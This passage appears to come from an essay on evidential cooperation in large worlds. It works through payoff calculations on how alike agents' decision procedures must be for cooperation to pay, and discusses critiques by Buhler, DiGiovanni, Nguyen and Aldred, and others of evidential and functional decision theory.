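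The argument depends on correlations between the decisions of agents with *different* values, since an agent and its exact copy already want the same things and have nothing to trade. Such correlations are possible because two players can care about entirely different things and still face the same pattern of utilities. If theory, utilities and credences were enough to fix a decision, a stranger who matched an agent in all three would have to choose as the agent does. If the decision also depends on what each of them notices, or on how each turned its values into numbers, sharing a theory is weaker evidence that they will choose alike.

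In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Buhler points out that we can treat linked agents as a fair sample of everyone willing to cooperate in this way only if we also assume that whatever links their decisions has little to do with whatever gave them their values.

### How alike is alike enough

Suppose the payoffs to an agent, in units of utility, are these:

| | Stranger cooperates | Stranger defects |
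|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let r be the probability that the two choose alike, and suppose it is the same whichever act the agent considers. An evidential agent then calculates

EU(cooperate) = 3r

EU(defect) = r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is better when 3r is greater than 5 − 4r, which means when r is above 5/7, or about 0.714.

Now suppose that four parts of the agents' decision procedures have to match: their decision theory, what they notice, how they handle evidence and how they build utilities from values. Each part matches with probability m, independently of the others. If all four match, the agents certainly choose alike. Otherwise they agree half the time, by chance. Then

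r = m⁴ + (1 − m⁴)/2

| What has to match | Chance that each part matches | r | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory only | 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| All four parts | 0.9 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 1.69 |
| All four parts | 0.8 | 0.70 | 2.11 | 2.18 |

An agent that is 80 per cent sure the stranger shares its decision theory, and thinks nothing else matters, cooperates by a wide margin. If it gives 80 per cent to each of the four parts, it defects by a narrow one. With these payoffs, the threshold for m is about 0.81.

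The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured m for any pair of agents. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because agents who match in one respect are probably more likely to match in others. People from the same profession, for example, tend to read evidence alike and notice the same things. If the four parts always matched or differed together, 0.8 for each part would again give an r of 0.90.

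Cooperating can become the better choice when agents who don't match cooperate less often, because a defector then has fewer cooperators to exploit. Suppose those agents cooperate 30 per cent of the time instead of half the time, whatever the agent does. At m = 0.8, cooperating is then worth 1.76 and defecting 1.71.

A high rate of agreement isn't enough by itself, either. If two unconnected players each cooperate in 90 per cent of their games out of habit, they agree in 82 per cent of games, well above 5/7, but neither player's choice is evidence about the other's. An evidential agent in this position expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

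So the agent really needs two probabilities. Let a be the probability that the stranger cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that the stranger cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is better when

3a > 1 + 4b

Let a be the probability that the other agent cooperates if you cooperate, and b the probability that it cooperates if you defect. For the habitual players, a and b are both 0.9. For exact copies, a is 1 and b is 0. The argument for distant cooperation requires a gap between a and b, but a shared habit or culture can raise both without creating a difference between them.

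### Conditions for a link

Buhler calls two agents *decision-entangled* when one agent's decision is evidence of the other's, and lists three things this requires. The agents need compatible decision theories, so that both take such links into account or both ignore them. Given the same evidence, they must reach the same conclusions, at least about whether they are linked. And the evidence they have seen must be similar enough for them to reach those conclusions.

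This list requires more than a shared decision theory, but it is shorter than the list in the calculation. It leaves out whether the agent ever thinks of cooperating and how it compares its own aims with other agents'. It also requires the two agents to have similar evidence, which the calculation assumed.

Buhler thinks that people rarely meet even these conditions, because the way they form beliefs is so unstable. For example, someone might accept an argument from a friend but reject it from a stranger, or accept it only in a good mood. On an ambitious day, Buhler would start by assuming that there is no link, look for reasons to revise that assumption, estimate how likely a link is, and calculate whether to cooperate. On a less ambitious day, Buhler would defect without looking for a link, thinking one too unlikely to be worth the time.

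This is another case of the problem of limited computation. Buhler's decision theory and values are the same on both days, but the amount of thinking differs, so even two recent versions of the same person may not be good evidence about each other. Their decisions may still be linked, because the two versions agree whenever the longer calculation also ends in defection. An observer who knew how often Buhler felt ambitious could estimate how often they disagree.

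### Whether a link is a fact or a credence

Buhler treats a link between two agents' decisions as an objective feature of the world, like the wiring between two lamps, and admits that this is controversial. An evidential agent doesn't need any such fact to decide. Sylvester Kollin, who wrote part of Nguyen and Aldred's article, quotes Arif Ahmed's distinction between how often two things occur together and how strongly an agent believes that one occurs, supposing the other does. Ahmed says that evidential decision theory relies only on the strength of that belief.

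If so, people with the same evidence can disagree about a link just as they can about a bridge. Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 0.6 that her reasoning and Sam's amount to the same procedure, and thinks they will otherwise agree half the time. Her r is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so she cooperates. Sam has the same evidence and also thinks they will otherwise agree half the time, but he gives a probability of only 0.3 that the procedure is the same. His r is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so he defects. Ruth gets 0 and Sam gets 5. Each chose correctly by their own credences, and disagreeing about whether they were alike was enough to make them choose differently.

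The link may be subjective in this sense, but Ruth's payoffs depend on what the other player actually does. If she plays against a program that always cooperates and mistakenly thinks it reasons as she does, she gets 3 when she could have had 5. Against a program that always defects, the same mistake lowers her payoff by 1. How well she does over many such games depends on how well founded her beliefs about similarity are, and her decision theory doesn't supply those beliefs.

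Knowing more about oneself can also weaken a link. Kollin discusses a standard objection to evidential decision theory, in which Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but one condition tends to cause both. An evidential agent should seemingly abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the condition. Ellery Eells and Ahmed reply that Susan plausibly feels a desire to smoke before she chooses. Once she has noticed the desire, she already has evidence of the condition, and smoking adds no more.

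Something similar can happen to an agent considering distant cooperation. Suppose it notices that it finds the argument appealing. It takes this as evidence that similar agents elsewhere do too, so it expects most of them to cooperate. If a is 0.85 and b is 0.75, cooperating is worth 2.55 and defecting 4, so the agent should defect, even though it is more confident than before that the others are like it. Exact copies don't have this problem, because however much each has learned about itself, the last step of their reasoning is the same, so each copy's choice still settles the other's.

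Functional decision theory replaces the question about evidence with the question of whether the stranger's choice would be different if the agent's decision function had a different output. For an exact copy, the answer is plainly yes. Nguyen and Aldred say that the theory has no clear formal version, so it isn't clear whether or how the answer extends to near-copies. jessicata (2026) goes further in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, arguing that the theory is ill-defined. To apply it, an agent has to say what would follow if a program returned something other than what it provably does return, and in jessicata's view there are no facts about this.

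If that is right, functional agents can't use their theory to settle how similar two agents must be to count as deciding alike. They would need a further convention for near-copies, and two agents who both called their theory "functional" could adopt different ones.

### Links between agents who share values

Even if distant agents' decisions are linked, the links may be mostly between agents who want the same things. Buhler argues for this by analogy with evolution. When two animals look and behave alike, the reason is usually common ancestry, and only occasionally have separate lineages arrived at the same design. Buhler expects linked decisions, similarly, to come mostly from shared genes, experiences or mental architecture, which also shape what an agent values. So if we learn that an agent is linked to us, we should expect its values to be closer to ours than those of a random agent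 who accepts the argument for cooperation.

To support this, Buhler asks us to imagine a woman playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Her opponent is either herself before lunch or a random superrational agent who shares no origin with her. Most people would bet that her earlier self is more likely to decide as she does.

That seems right for a single pair, but it doesn't settle how the links add up, because there may be vastly more strangers than near-copies. The comparison with animals also depends on the problem. Two students from unrelated schools will both say that seven times eight is 56, because arithmetic has one right answer and they can both find it. Hofstadter's superrationality likewise assumes that all rational thinkers reach the same answer to the same problem. Whether to spend resources on the values of unseen aliens looks more like the questions on which permissivists expect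 reasonable people to differ than like arithmetic.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model of decision-making. The model makes it plausible that agents' decisions correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that the argument for evidential cooperation gives practical guidance to humans and early AI systems, and probably even to advanced superintelligences.

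An agent's values could affect the rest of its decision procedure, as when the engineer who wanted her bridge to open on time dismissed an unwelcome report. In the matching calculation, suppose an agent matches agents with different values in decision theory with probability 0.9, but in each of the other three parts with probability only 0.7. Then r is 0.65, and the agent defects against them. If it matches agents who share its values with probability 0.9 in every part, r is 0.83, and it would cooperate with them.

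A larger example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a million agents care only about art and another million care only about wilderness. Each agent controls a separate region, where it can produce either 3 units of what it values or 2 units each of art and wilderness. If everyone compromises, art and wilderness each get 4 million units, compared with 3 million if nobody does.

An art lover who compromises gives up 1 unit of art at home. Its choice is also evidence about how everyone else chooses. Each additional art lover who compromises reduces the amount of art by another unit, while each additional wilderness lover who compromises adds 2 units.

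| Rise in each art lover's chance of compromising | Rise in each wilderness lover's chance | Art lost | Art gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 20,000 | +10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 20,000 | −80,000 |

In the second row, compromising is still evidence that 10,000 wilderness lovers will do the same. But it is even stronger evidence that other art lovers will give up art, so it is bad news by the agent's own values.

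This affects a common reply to doubts about weak links, which is that small influences add up in a large world. Nguyen and Aldred make this argument using an illustration from Oesterheld. If a box holds a million balls and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. This answers the worry that a weak link means no effect at all. It doesn't help in the second row of the table, because a universe ten times as large would multiply the gains and the losses alike. Nguyen and Aldred set aside an agent's influence on its exact copies because the copies share its values, but the copies matter here because each one that compromises gives up a unit of art.

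A favour that produces more for the other side, or a different population, could reverse the result in the second row. If a compromising agent still gave up only 1 unit but produced 30 for the other side, the gain to art would be 300,000 and compromising would be worthwhile. It would also be worthwhile if there were ten times as many wilderness lovers and the same number of art lovers. So if DiGiovanni's claim is true, distant cooperation can still be worthwhile in some cases, but an agent has to estimate how large each group is and how strongly it is linked to each.

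Buhler thinks people can't make such estimates. For a person to act on the argument, there would have to be linked agents with different values, and the person would need to know roughly what those values are and in what proportions, and how to serve them better than by carrying on as before. Buhler mainly disputes the second requirement, because learning the values and their proportions would take simulations accurate enough to follow tiny causes through to large effects. These would probably take more resources than any trade could return. Until someone has a better method, Buhler recommends pursuing one's original aims. Buhler wrote this in 2023, warned that it overstated Buhler's confidence, and now considers DiGiovanni's version of the case better.

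### A commitment that many agents could make

Distant agents also have different options. Real agents have no single action that counts as cooperating, and what counts as doing nothing may vary from one agent to another. Nguyen and Aldred know of unpublished work that treats this problem as serious enough to make the whole argument irrelevant. Their best guess is that it isn't, because instead of choosing a particular act, an agent can make a more general commitment to do its best, from now on, for the combined values of all the agents it is cooperating with.

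They reply that such a commitment is natural enough to be salient to many different agents, that agents are able to make it, and that they are all in a reasonably similar situation when they consider it. If these claims are true, each agent's commitment is evidence of the others', even if one agent could plant forests and another could only write letters. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden supports the idea with a general procedure that recommends departing from one's own values only when the expected result is good by those values. The case for following this procedure is abstract and doesn't refer to the agent's particular circumstances, so other agents' choice to follow it is plausibly much like one's own.

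Whether the commitment is salient, though, may depend on an agent's values. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests that people whose priorities conflict with other people's may already spend a lot of time thinking about cooperation. They would then be more likely to discover the argument early and act on it. An agent whose aims nobody opposes might never think of it. The agents who make the commitment would then be unrepresentative, partly because of their values.

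It is also doubtful that an agent can bind itself as the reply requires. Suppose a woman makes the commitment on Monday, and on Friday she could do a day's work that would greatly advance strangers' values but barely advance her own. She already knows what she decided on Monday, so her choice on Friday is no further evidence about who else made the commitment. At most, it is evidence about what agents in situations like her Friday one will choose. The differences between concrete situations, which the general commitment was supposed to avoid, then matter again.

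She could try to change herself on Monday instead, for example by living among people with different values until she shares them. But this would be hard to undo if the argument were wrong, and the more specific her plan became, the fewer distant agents would face the same choice. An updateless agent would have less trouble, because on Friday it would still follow the policy that looked best beforehand. Nguyen and Aldred say that deciding this way strengthens the case for cooperation. People mostly don't decide this way, so a link that holds between updateless agents may not extend to them.

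Agents can also disagree about what "combined values" means. To combine art and wilderness, an agent needs a common scale, and different scales can lead to opposite choices, as in the example of the job seeker weighing pay against free time. Two agents could therefore make the commitment in the same words and then favour different compromises. Finnveden answers that the policy must either be a natural point for agents to coordinate on or still work when others arrive at somewhat different policies.

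Even a difference that doesn't affect anyone's payoffs can make coordination harder. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) imagines 1,000 identical agents who can each pay 1 dollar to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, each agent who didn't gets a million dollars, and volunteers get nothing. The agents can't communicate or randomise. They all see the same things, so they all act alike. Either everyone loses a dollar or nobody does, so they shouldn't volunteer.

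If each agent can see its own serial number from 1 to 1,000, an ideal outcome becomes possible, in which exactly one agent volunteers and the rest collect their million. According to loops, causal and evidential agents still don't volunteer. Functional agents who choose one act at a time probably don't either, because their different numbers make their decisions count as independent. Functional agents who choose a whole policy before seeing their numbers can do better, for example with "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does".

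But "number 2 volunteers and nobody else does" is exactly as good, and so are 998 other policies. The 2017 account of functional decision theory gives no rule for breaking such ties. Identical agents will all break the tie the same way, but agents who merely share the theory may not, even if they also have the same attitude to money and the same beliefs about the game. Suppose each agent is equally likely to favour having agent 1 volunteer or having agent 1,000 volunteer, and expects the rest to favour the same policy it does. With probability one quarter, agent 1 leaves the job to agent 1,000 while agent 1,000 leaves it to agent 1, and nobody gets anything.
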